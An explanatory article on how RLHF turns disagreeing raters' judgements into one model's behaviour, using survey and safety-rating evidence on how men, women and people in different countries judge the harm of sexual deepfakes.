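# Combining people's preferences into AI behaviour when groups disagree about how serious a harm is

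## How pooled ratings decide what a model will do

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. This makes it fluent, but Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model at this stage tends to reproduce whatever patterns its training text contains, including harmful and prejudiced speech. Developers therefore train the model further on people's judgements of its outputs. These people are called raters, and all the raters for one model form its rater pool.

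Raters disagree about whether something is wrong and also about how serious it is. Sexual deepfakes, for example, are realistic AI-made sexual or nude images or videos of a real, identifiable person who did not consent to them. (Definitions vary. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of such images on the social network X, includes AI-made intimate imagery that someone either produces or shares without consent, so a picture made with permission and leaked later would qualify.) When Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, respondents in every country judged such material harmful, especially women. A rater pool can therefore agree that something is harmful and still disagree widely about how serious it is. But the ratings are used to train a single model, which either helps with a given request or refuses,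 so some step between the ratings and the model's behaviour has to settle the disagreement.

### From a rating to a behaviour

The best-known way to train on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne breaks into four steps. Raters compare or rank several outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their answers. A second program, the reward model, learns from the results to score any output. The developer then adjusts the original model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

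Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cruel joke about a classmate. The model drafts two replies, one with the joke and one that declines, and a rater picks the better one. This is called a pairwise comparison. It records which reply the rater preferred, but not how strongly.

Raters never see most of what the model will later write. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways the reward model has to generalise: from rated responses to unrated ones, from the training prompts to new ones, and from the sampled raters to the wider public. A few people's ratings of one cruel joke therefore affect how the model responds to requests that none of them imagined.

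Training can also enlarge small differences. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Halpern and colleagues note that where this penalty is weak, even a small gap in score can shift much of the model's behaviour towards the higher-scoring response. If the pool splits 55 to 45 in favour of helping, the resulting model may help almost always, rather than 55 times in 100.

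Some developers skip parts of this sequence. Direct preference optimisation trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, and Coyne thinks nearly all of the analysis carries over to it. In constitutional AI, people write down principles and a language model makes the comparisons. This moves the disagreement to an earlier stage but doesn't remove it. Somebody must still decide who has a say in the principles and how to combine their views, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*.

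### A voting rule, intended or not

A reward model gives each output a single number. This is reasonable if raters differ only because some of them were tired or misread the question, since the errors tend to cancel and the number estimates a judgment they all share. But when raters differ because they hold different values, reward modelling "becomes a form of preference aggregation", as Halpern and colleagues put it. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, shows that the same ballots can elect different winners under different voting rules.

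Conitzer and colleagues give a small example in which the same 23 ballots produce a different winner under each of three voting methods. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. Here those results form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so the method discards the narrowest one, A's win over B, and B wins.

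When developers choose a formula for fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons, they also choose a rule for resolving disagreement, even if nobody involved thinks of it as one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this point about every training objective that learns from preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, in an idealised setting, the standard formula ranks outputs exactly as a Borda count would. Many developers first replace each split among raters with the majority's answer to remove what they take for noise, which gives them a different voting rule.

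A vote also requires deciding who votes. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish the people an AI system will affect from the smaller group a developer can ask, and look for ways to make the smaller group representative of the larger. This is harder than usual for sexual deepfakes, because the person with the most at stake is the one shown in the image, who is usually neither the user nor a rater.

### What a rating may mean

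It helps to know what raters were asked before pooling their ratings. A rater who marks a picture "very harmful" may mean that it harms them, that it harms someone else, or that no model should be allowed to produce it. Researchers who ask about these separately get different answers.

For *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 American adults to imagine that a stranger or an intimate partner had made an AI video of them without their knowledge. The video showed them performing a sexual act in some versions, and playing a sport or saying something in others. Respondents answered as the person shown, and one wrote that "my body and how it looks belongs to me".

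People who rate AI images for a living are usually looking at pictures of other people, or of nobody real. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the judgements of 637 raters on 1,000 AI-made images. Each rater saw about 50 and answered two questions on a five-point scale: "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" On average, raters gave higher scores on the second question. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), who describe the same ratings in *Whose View of Safety?*, report that raters picked "Not at all harmful" considerably more often when they answered for themselves.

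Both questions, though, concern the picture's viewers and leave out its effect on the person in it. A rater could be unmoved by a fake nude of a politician, expect most viewers to feel the same, and still think it a serious wrong to her. That rater would have no obvious way to record this view on either scale.

How toxic people find a comment doesn't settle whether they think it should be allowed. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 US residents rate 20 online comments each. Participants said how toxic each comment was, whether they personally wanted to see it, and whether it should be allowed online. When they didn't want to see a comment, they also wanted it removed from the internet 70% of the time. But 30% of participants would never remove a comment, and about one in ten of that group had rated at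 least one comment "Extremely toxic". What people would allow also depends on the tool used. Most Americans would allow people to insult the flag, but far fewer would allow AI-generated content that does so, according to Jacob Mchangama, director of The Future of Free Speech, quoted in Angele Latham's article on the organisation's survey.

Some ratings don't express the rater's own opinion. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark for AI models, instructs raters to apply its written policy "Regardless of personal views and beliefs". Such ratings show how each rater reads the policy, so treating them as separate votes would count the policy author's view many times.

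Coyne argues that developers should decide which of three roles their raters play. Raters may extend the developer's own views to new cases, supply evidence about a fact or about what the community thinks, or hold some authority of their own, as a "mini-legislature" that stands in for the public. OpenAI's researchers openly gave raters the first role when they built InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, writing in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences". That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit".

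The wording of the question can influence which job a rater does. Answering "Which best fits company policy?" is a different task from answering "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" In Coyne's reading, many, if not most, instructions in the research literature don't specify the task, which may partly explain why raters so often disagree. Raters for InstructGPT were instructed to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A conscientious rater could judge that by the company's rules, the community's standards or their own conscience, and a pool will probably include raters who use each of these.

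### Severity, intensity and three families of rules

Severity is how bad a person judges a harm to be, as distinct from whether they judge it to be a harm at all. Intensity is how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, such as a model refusing instead of helping. The two usually rise together, but not always. Some participants in Kumar's survey called a comment extremely toxic and would still remove nothing, so they judged the harm severe without having a correspondingly strong preference for removal.

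A pairwise comparison records which response is preferred, but not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. The example concerns a single developer weighing prompts against each other, so it doesn't directly cover conflicts between people. Pairwise comparisons omit the same information in those conflicts, but somebody must also say whether one person's 100 and another person's 0.2 are on a common scale. Such a claim is called an interpersonal comparison.

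Three kinds of rule could turn such judgements into behaviour. Under majority rule, the model does what more people prefer, and each person counts once.

An intensity-weighted rule multiplies each preference by its strength and selects the behaviour with the highest total. The worst-off-group rule also uses strengths, but selects the behaviour that is best for the group that would fare worst.

A rights-based rule first excludes certain acts against a person, then lets preferences decide among the remaining options. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that "resist aggregation", whereas utilitarianism aims for the greatest total happiness. Gabriel also suspects that the utilitarian approach is easier to build, because reinforcement learning already works by maximising a score, while reliable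 respect for rights may be hard to specify that way.

### Four requests and an invented rater pool

Four requests to an AI model bring out where these rules agree and where they part:

- **(a)** Make a sexual deepfake of a real person, for the user to post publicly.
- **(b)** Make one for the user to view in private.
- **(c)** Help the user find existing sexual deepfakes of a celebrity.
- **(d)** Write a romantic story about two fictional adult men.

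Requests (a) to (c) follow the survey by Brigham and colleagues, which distinguished between creating such material, sharing it and seeking it out. Respondents strongly opposed creating and sharing it but disagreed far more about seeking it out, so (c) is the natural test case for a rule about disagreement. In (c), the model would only help one more person see images of the celebrity that someone else has already made.

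Request (d) involves no depicted person, but some people would still object to it. The Future of Free Speech (2025) surveyed 33 countries and found opinion divided on whether to allow statements that support homosexual relationships, with women more tolerant of such statements than men. A love story is not a statement of support, so the survey is only a rough guide to how raters would judge one. But it gives reason to expect some objections, probably from different people than those who object to (c).

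In an invented example, 100 raters, 50 women and 50 men, judge request (c). Fifty-five mildly favour helping and rate it +1 each, while 45 strongly object and rate it −6 each. Refusing scores 0.

| Request (c) | Favour helping (+1 each) | Object to helping (−6 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 30 |
| Men | 35 | 15 |
| All raters | 55 | 45 |

Pooling the scores assumes a common scale, on which one objector's −6 is six times as strong as one supporter's +1. Developers have to work to establish such a scale. The hundred raters also don't include the celebrity.

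Request (d) again gets 55 at +1, 45 at −6, and 0 for refusing, but the objectors are different people. Those who object to (c) are concerned about the celebrity, while those who object to (d) disapprove of the romance itself or of anyone reading about it. A developer who saw only the totals could not tell the two requests apart.

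## How men and women, and people in different countries, judge sexual deepfakes

The 55 to 45 split over request (c) is invented. In real surveys, men and women, and people in every country covered so far, mostly agree that making and sharing sexual deepfakes is wrong, but they differ over how wrong it is. Opinion is close to evenly split only on viewing or looking for such material.

### Broad agreement that it is wrong

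The widest evidence comes from Umbach and colleagues, who had the polling firm YouGov survey 16,693 adults in May and June 2023, with at least 1,600 in each of ten countries: Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States. Only 28% knew even a little about sexual deepfakes, so everyone first read a short explanation of how AI can put another person's face on a pornographic actor. Respondents then rated whether various acts should be a crime, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) through 0 ("Not sure") to 2 (definitely yes).

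The average score was above zero for every act in every country, but it varied by act. Sharing a sexual deepfake of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than viewing one. Paying someone to make one scored 0.33 higher than making it oneself, perhaps because people took the payment as a sign of malice. Whether the depicted person was famous made almost no difference (0.03 points, both for paying and for viewing). Respondents took real images more seriously than fakes. Sharing a real intimate image without consent scored 0.27 higher than sharing a sexual deepfake, and filming or photographing someone without consent scored 0.56 higher than making one.

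Umbach and colleagues also asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that "People shouldn't get upset if someone creates a digitally altered video" of them without permission. The median answer in all ten countries was 1, the strongest disagreement.

A question about crime doesn't quite measure how harmful people think an act is, because someone can find an act vile and still not want the police involved. The scale also has "Not sure" at its midpoint, so a score of 2 may reflect how certain respondents are as much as how serious they think the act is.

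Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) asked about harm more directly in *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*. Working for the consultancy Crest Advisory, they surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in April 2025. While 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, most respondents thought that other crimes, such as having a phone stolen, were more harmful. In *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) attributed this ranking partly to people not seeing the images as "real", and contrasted it with earlier studies in which victims described effects like those of sexual assault.

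### Where opinion divides

Viewing had the lowest scores of any act in Umbach and colleagues' survey. Its average was above zero in each country, meaning that it favoured criminalisation, but the median was commonly −0.5. In a country with that median, at least half of respondents were unsure whether viewing should be a crime or leaned against the idea. Majority rule would therefore not criminalise viewing there, but a rule that adds up scores would.

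Brigham and colleagues found a similar division over seeking out the material. In December 2023, they asked 315 American respondents to judge three of 18 scenarios each about an AI video of themselves. The scenarios differed in who made the video, what act it showed and whether the motive was harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure. Respondents rated five actions in each scenario from "Totally unacceptable" to "Totally acceptable". In the median scenario, 90% rejected creating the video and about 94% rejected sharing it, in a private chat or in public, but only 53% rejected seeking it out.

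Those percentages also cover innocuous videos, such as one of the respondent playing a sport. People were stricter about sexual ones. Even in the sexual scenario they objected to least, where an intimate partner made the video for sexual pleasure, 82% rejected creating it.

Brigham and colleagues also compared their partner-made sexual deepfakes with real nude images that one partner had sent to the other. Of 153 people who answered, 140 found it totally unacceptable to share either kind in a private chat, and 145 of 151 said the same about posting either kind publicly. Only 45 of 154 found it totally unacceptable to seek out either kind. The other 109 did not all approve, because they include people who chose "Somewhat unacceptable" and people who fully condemned seeking out only one of the two kinds.

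The wording may explain part of this leniency. The scenario says that "someone" searches online for a video matching a description but gives no reason for the search, so respondents could picture either a worried friend or a voyeur. Brigham and colleagues offer another explanation, drawn from the media scholar Charles Ess, that responsibility online can feel shared among a crowd, so one more viewer seems to make no difference. They reject that reasoning, citing a legal argument that each new viewer intrudes on the person's privacy again.

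In the Crest survey, around 25% of people accepted or felt neutral about viewing, sharing, creating or selling sexual deepfakes. Since 92% called such material harmful, at least 17% must have called it harmful without calling it unacceptable. The 25% combines people who approve with people who are neutral. NPCC reports the two groups separately for one scenario, in which someone makes a sexual deepfake of their partner, tells them about it, and shares it with other people after an argument. Thirteen per cent said this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and another 9% were neutral.

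That is a surprisingly large minority for an act of spite, and well above the roughly 6% who didn't reject sharing in Brigham's typical scenario. But the two samples differ. Brigham's respondents were Americans on a paid research platform, and two-thirds of them were Democrats or leaned that way. They were also judging videos of themselves. People may find it easier to excuse the same act when the video shows somebody else, as it does for most raters.

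In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) gave short scenarios to 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents strongly condemned sexual deepfakes, but they judged content made purely for personal use less severely than content meant for distribution. They also judged deepfakes of celebrities less severely than deepfakes of intimate partners. Umbach and colleagues found that people judged deepfakes of celebrities almost as severely as deepfakes of "ordinary people", so a partner's betrayal may explain the gap that Henry, Beard and Given found.

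People's reported behaviour follows the same pattern as their judgements. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of more than 7,000 people in the same three countries. Eighteen per cent said they had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, while 3.2% said they had created, shared or threatened to share them.

On this evidence, a pool drawn from the public would reject request (a), a deepfake for public posting, by a very large margin. It would also reject (b), a deepfake for private viewing, though with more exceptions. Request (c), finding existing deepfakes of a celebrity, combines the features people judge most leniently: the material already exists, the user only wants to look at it, and the person in it is famous. But none of these surveys asked whether an AI model should help, and someone who would excuse a person for viewing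 a deepfake might still not want a chatbot to help find it.

### How far apart men and women are

Women in Umbach and colleagues' survey judged every act involving sexual deepfakes more strictly than men did. The gap was widest for viewing, at 0.58 points, and narrowest for paying someone to make a deepfake of an ordinary person, at 0.37. Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.41 for viewing and 0.28 for paying. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

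In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues measured perceived harm directly, in an experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia in November 2024. Each participant saw one AI-made nude image of a man or a woman who was Black, East Asian or white. None of the images showed a real person. Participants imagined that someone had taken a clothed photo from social media, run it through an "undressing" app and posted the result. They then rated three statements about harm from 1 to 5, such as that making the image "could seriously hurt the person pictured".

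Women and men both rated the harm near the top of the scale, but women's ratings were about a quarter of a point higher on average. Women averaged 4.23 for creating the image and 4.28 for sharing it, compared with 3.98 and 4.01 for men. Men also held the person who made the image slightly less responsible (4.28 against 4.41), but the two sexes did not differ reliably in how much they blamed the person depicted.

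Ratings varied far more among people of the same sex than between the averages for women and men. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, was 0.71 among women and 0.77 among men, about three times the gap between the two averages. In Eaton and colleagues' analysis, a participant's sex accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in harm ratings. If the ratings followed bell curves, a woman picked at random would rate the harm higher than a man picked at random about 59 times in 100. The same calculation gives 61 in 100 for the wider gap over viewing in Umbach and colleagues' survey. These figures are approximate because real ratings bunch at the top of the scale, but they show that knowing a person's sex does little to help predict their rating.

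The invented pool exaggerates the gap between women and men. In it, 60% of women and 30% of men object to request (c), a difference about twice as large as the largest that Umbach and colleagues measured.

A modest difference between men and women can still change the result of a close vote. If opinion on viewing were evenly split overall, a *d* of 0.41 would put about 58% of women and 42% of men on the strict side, so a pool of women would reject what a pool of men would allow. Nearly everyone condemns public sharing, so both pools would reject it even with the same gap. The difference between men and women therefore matters most for requests like (c).

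Brigham and colleagues compare men with a group made up of women and eight non-binary or agender respondents, and report the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 2.45 means that men's odds of giving a more accepting answer were 2.45 times the comparison group's. If 10% of the comparison group accepted something, about 21% of men would.

| Act | Men's odds of a more accepting answer | 95% confidence interval |
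|---|---|---|
| Creating the video | 2.45 | 1.45 to 4.15 |
| Sharing it privately | 2.12 | 1.21 to 3.70 |
| Sharing it publicly | 1.77 | 0.88 to 3.55 |
| Resharing it publicly | 1.41 | 0.75 to 2.66 |
| Seeking it out | 1.51 | 0.76 to 2.99 |

An interval that includes 1 means that the data are compatible with no difference. Only the intervals for creating and private sharing exclude 1. This need not conflict with Umbach and colleagues, who found the widest gap for viewing, because the interval for seeking out reaches almost to 3, and a sample of 315 could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size. Umbach and colleagues had more than fifty times as many respondents, so their study is the better guide to whether men and women differ over viewing.

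The smaller survey suggests that the gap over creation comes partly from men's greater acceptance of sexual deepfakes made by an intimate partner. When the maker was a partner instead of a stranger, men's odds of a more accepting answer were about 6.3 times as high, while the comparison group's were only about 1.75 times as high. (These figures follow Brigham and colleagues' regression table. They swap the groups in their text, but their respondents' comments agree with the table, since most of the people who accepted a partner's sexual deepfake as a compliment, or as part of the partner's fantasy, were men.) Once the analysis allowed for this difference in how the groups judged partners, the general difference between men and everyone else was no longer statistically significant. The comparison group also distinguished more sharply between sexual and non-sexual videos. Its odds of acceptance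 were nearly 11 times as high when the video showed the respondent saying something instead of performing a sexual act, compared with about 3.4 times as high for men.

Dean Fido, Jaya Rao and Craig Harper found a similar pattern in an earlier study, published in 2022, that varied the person depicted. According to Umbach and colleagues' summary, women in that study saw more harm to victims, and men were more likely to create such images. Respondents also judged deepfakes less harmful when they depicted celebrities, especially male ones, and when they were made for private gratification rather than shared.

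In the Crest survey, people who found sexual deepfakes acceptable were more likely to be men under 45. They were also more likely to watch pornography, feel positively about AI and hold views the researchers classed as aligned with misogyny. The broadcaster LBC reported that the researchers described the association with age and gender as limited.

### How far apart countries are

Differences between countries look about as large as those between men and women, and are harder to interpret. In Eaton and colleagues' experiment, Americans rated the harm of creating the image at 3.96 on average, against 4.17 in the United Kingdom and 4.19 in Australia. For sharing it, the averages were 4.00, 4.23 and 4.22. Americans also blamed the depicted person more and the maker less.

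Eaton and colleagues suggest three reasons: greater social conservatism in the United States, the lack of an American law against creating such images, and a political climate less supportive of women's rights. They call these reasons speculative because they tested none of them. All three fit poorly with Umbach and colleagues' results, in which the United States scored the same as Australia and South Korea on the statement that people shouldn't get upset.

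| Country | Agreement that people shouldn't get upset (average, 1 to 7) | Respondents reporting that they had been victims of a sexual deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1.8 | 3.7% |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 3.1% |
| United States | 1.8 | 2.3% |
| France | 1.7 | 1.6% |
| Poland | 1.6 | 0.9% |
| Mexico | 1.5 | 2.9% |
| Belgium | 1.5 | 0.7% |
| Netherlands | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Denmark | 1.4 | 1.0% |
| Spain | 1.4 | 1.4% |

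Eaton and colleagues found a clear difference between Americans and Australians, and Umbach and colleagues found none on this question. The two teams asked different questions, about eighteen months apart, so both results may be right. Ranking countries by how seriously they take sexual deepfakes from either result would be rash, because the whole range in the table is 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

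The comments respondents wrote for Umbach and colleagues differed more visibly between countries. Among those who left a usable comment, 61% in France condemned sexual deepfakes, compared with 26% in South Korea. But 55% of the South Korean comments demanded stronger laws, a concern that counting only condemnations would have missed. The comments are weak evidence, because only 7.8% of respondents left a usable one and the two researchers who sorted them into themes agreed only slightly more often than chance.

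The race of the woman depicted can also affect how serious people think the harm is, and this effect can differ by country. American participants in Eaton and colleagues' experiment rated the harm of creating the image at 3.78 when it showed a Black woman, 4.05 when it showed an East Asian woman and 4.11 when it showed a white woman. British and Australian participants made no comparable distinction. The 0.33 difference between the ratings for Black and white women is larger than the overall difference between male and female participants. Eaton and colleagues had predicted it from American stereotypes of Black women as promiscuous. However, the study tested many combinations and found this difference for creating the image but not for sharing it, so the result needs replicating. If it holds up, relying on a pool of American raters would give some depicted people less protection than others,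 and averaging over all images would hide this.

These comparisons cover only ten countries, with none in Africa, South Asia or the Middle East and just one in Latin America. Umbach and colleagues also warn that the language people use about pornography and abuse depends on culture, so a given score may not mean the same thing in Mexico as in Denmark.

### Why men and women might differ

One explanation is that women face more of the risk. Eaton and colleagues cite a count by the detection company Sensity, which reported that 96% of the deepfakes it found were sexual and that these mostly showed women. In the Crest survey, women were more likely than men to worry that someone would make a deepfake of them. Women also reported more fear of deepfakes in *Behind the Deepfake*, another British survey. Fear of becoming a target could make people judge the act more severely.

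But the chance of becoming a victim can't account for the whole gap. Brigham and colleagues told every respondent to imagine that the video already existed, which made the risk equal for everyone, and men were still more accepting of its creation than women were. Eaton and colleagues found that men rated the harm lower than women did whether the image showed a man or a woman. If each sex simply cared more about its own members, men should have rated the harm about as high as women did when the image showed a man.

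Direct experience explains the gap between men and women even less well. In Umbach and colleagues' survey, more men than women said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them (1.6% against 0.7%) or had threatened to share one (1.6% against 0.8%). The difference for actual sharing (1.5% against 1.0%) was too small to be reliable. If being a victim makes people see more harm, men's averages should have been slightly higher than women's. Any such effect would be tiny because there are so few victims. Even if 2% of men had moved from one end of the crime scale to the other, the average for all men would have shifted by 0.08 points, and the gap between men and women for viewing was 0.58.

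It is unclear why men report more victimisation when most sexual deepfakes online show women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that blackmailers, who often target men, may threaten victims with images that never appear online. The actresses and singers shown in much of the public material are also unlikely to answer a YouGov survey. Many victims never find out, especially when the images circulate in closed groups. With rates this low, a few careless or joking answers could also produce much of the difference. The figures cover only what people know about and choose to report, so they don't show that men are the main targets.

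Experience as a viewer is a more promising explanation for the gap between men and women, but it can't account for most of the leniency unless a great many people concealed their habits. Men reported more viewing, and people tend to go easy on what they do themselves, which would fit with the gap being widest for viewing. But only 6.2% of all respondents told Umbach and colleagues that they had watched a celebrity sexual deepfake, and far more than that declined to say that viewing should be a crime.

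A third explanation is the sexual double standard, by which people judge women more harshly than men for the same sexual behaviour. A fake nude may therefore damage a woman's reputation more than a man's. Brigham and colleagues think the likely reasons men were more relaxed about videos of themselves include this double standard, the men's view of such videos as flattering, and the greater power some of them hold in a relationship. Taken together, the men and women in Eaton and colleagues' experiment also saw more harm to a depicted woman than to a depicted man (4.17 against 4.04 for creation). Eaton and colleagues add that people often doubt male victims of sexual abuse because they assume men always want sex.

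Double standards explain why it matters who is in the picture better than they explain why men and women disagree about the same picture. A man who knows that a fake nude could ruin a woman's reputation has as much reason as a woman to rate the harm to her as high. So this explanation fits Brigham's survey, where the raters were also the people depicted, better than Eaton's experiment, where they weren't.

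Men may also take the harm less seriously because the image is fake. When Umbach and colleagues compared medians, men and women tended to agree about real intimate images but disagree about sexual deepfakes, which suggests that men don't simply care less about sexual privacy. However, medians on a five-point scale can hide a difference in averages, and other researchers have found that men play down the abuse of real images too. Eaton and colleagues cite one such study, by Flynn and colleagues in 2023, which covered the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

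Only one of these surveys, by Brigham and colleagues, even partly measured a proposed cause of the gap and checked whether the gap shrank after accounting for it. Their analysis included respondents' attitudes to sexual consent. People who thought establishing consent was more important were less accepting of non-consensual videos, but men remained more accepting than others after the researchers accounted for these attitudes.

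The cause of the disagreement matters to anyone combining the ratings. Two of Eaton's three statements about harm are predictions, that the person pictured could be seriously hurt and may feel sexually violated. Raters can be wrong about these, and victims' accounts are evidence against rating such an image as less serious than a stolen phone. If men's lower ratings come from not knowing what victims go through, averaging them with women's builds a factual error into the model, and giving raters better information would help more than changing the voting rule. Two people who know the same facts could more easily disagree about Brigham's question, which is whether an act is acceptable. In that case a developer has no factual error to correct and has to decide how much each person's judgement should count.

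## What safety raters' scores show, and how the choice of raters changes the result

Safety raters judge particular outputs, often dozens in a sitting, whereas the surveys asked about kinds of acts. As in the surveys, women give higher harm scores than men, though the gap is somewhat smaller.

### A pool built to compare groups

The most useful evidence is DIVE, a set of 1,000 AI-made images scored by 637 raters, which both Rastogi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues analysed. The researchers combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups into 30 groups, such as Black women aged 18 to 27, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each through the research platform Prolific. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had agreed in advance to see harmful content. People who find such images most upsetting are unlikely to agree to that,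 so the scores may be lower than the public's would be.

The images came from an earlier challenge in which participants looked for innocent-sounding prompts, such as "beautiful secretary", that made an image model produce something harmful. DIVE contains 300 images from the sexually explicit category, 250 from the violence category and 450 from the bias and stereotypes category. The researchers favoured images that an earlier group of trained safety raters had disagreed about, so DIVE has more borderline cases than an ordinary sample would.

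Raters scored harm to themselves and to others, picked the type of harm, and could add a comment. The average scores below are on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28 to 43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |
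| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Age made almost no difference to these averages. The gap between Black and white raters on the first question (0.43) was nearly twice the gap between women and men (0.23). Rastogi and colleagues estimated a 55% chance that a woman would score an image as more harmful than a man would, compared with the 59% to 61% estimated from the surveys. When raters judged harm to other people, that chance fell to 52%. A developer who asks about harm to others will therefore see less disagreement between men and women than one who asks raters for their own reaction.

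### The gap outside sexual content

The pattern of women giving higher scores barely changed when Wang and colleagues removed the 350 images that were explicitly sexual or related to gender. They were testing whether women gave higher scores because so many of the sexual images show women.

Wang and colleagues measured the gap between raters' scores for harm to themselves and harm to others, which was wider among men (0.36 points) than among women (0.22). They tested whether this difference between men and women depended on the 350 sexual and gender-related images. Their estimate of the difference was 0.155 with all the images and 0.140 without those 350. They concluded that the depiction of women did not drive women's higher harm scores, but the result supports this only indirectly, because it compares the gaps between raters' two scores rather than the harm scores themselves.

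Rastogi and colleagues simulated how the choice of raters affects safety tests. Many such tests average the scores of three to five raters and flag an image if the average passes a threshold. The researchers drew five women and five men at random for each image, repeated this 100 times, and kept the images on which the two panels usually reached different verdicts. Women flagged between 9 and 14 more images than men in each category, including violence and bias, and also flagged most of what men flagged. The difference was at most about 6% of the images in any category, in a set chosen for disagreement, so the choice of raters changed the verdict on a small number of close cases.

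The gap therefore extends beyond sexual content. This weakens explanations of men's leniency towards sexual deepfakes that apply only to sexual content, such as men's habits as viewers of such material. Part of the difference may be that women generally tend to see more harm, or to choose higher numbers for the same harm. DIVE can't show how large that part is for sexual deepfakes, because its raters did not answer any question about whether the person shown had consented.

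### Ratings of conversations

DIVE extended an approach that researchers had already tried on text. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Removing 19 raters for careless work left 57 women and 47 men. A group of 173 raters in the United States and India judged a second set of 990 conversations. Each conversation received at least 60 ratings, whereas most projects collect three to five.

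The number of raters matters even when they are chosen fairly. Suppose 45% of a very large pool object to request (c), which asks for help finding existing sexual deepfakes of a celebrity. If five raters were drawn at random, a majority would object about 41% of the time, compared with about 13% for 104 raters.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 models, often about controversial subjects, and score the replies on a slider. They then simulated panels of 100 people choosing one model for everybody. All-male panels tended to choose models that people who weren't men liked less than the ones a representative panel would have chosen. An all-white American panel did slightly better than a representative one for the population as a whole but left non-white people worse off, which the overall average alone would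 not have shown.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons in five countries, from samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They found that a balanced pool of raters is of little use if the answers they compare are all alike. When they drew four answers at a time from each of 21 models, the set usually contained none that reflected traditional values. If all of a model's draft replies to request (c) are refusals, raters can show which refusal they prefer, but not whether they would rather the model helped.

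Differences between raters can also survive training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 Americans and Germans rated replies to prompts about gender, and men rated the same replies 18% less toxic than women did. When the researchers trained seven models separately on women's and men's ratings, the versions trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text, but the toxicity scores differed by only 0.035. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no such training, but by only 0.158 when each set of ratings was first reduced to a majority vote. How the ratings were combined therefore mattered more than whether they came from women or men.

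On some topics, the choice of raters hardly changes the result. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten raters per scenario chose the better of two actions in everyday situations, and their choices were consistent across the nationalities, ages and genders recorded.

### Who rates for commercial developers

Commercial developers disclose much less about their data than these research projects, which describe their raters in detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found an average score of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects they were least open about. Stanford CRFM's summary of the findings, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a transparency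 report, compared with 74% in 2024.

One of the index's indicators covers the instructions that companies give to data workers, which a company could publish in full without revealing who the workers were. Some developers may have described their raters elsewhere, but members of the public probably can't find out what share of the raters behind a current chatbot were women.

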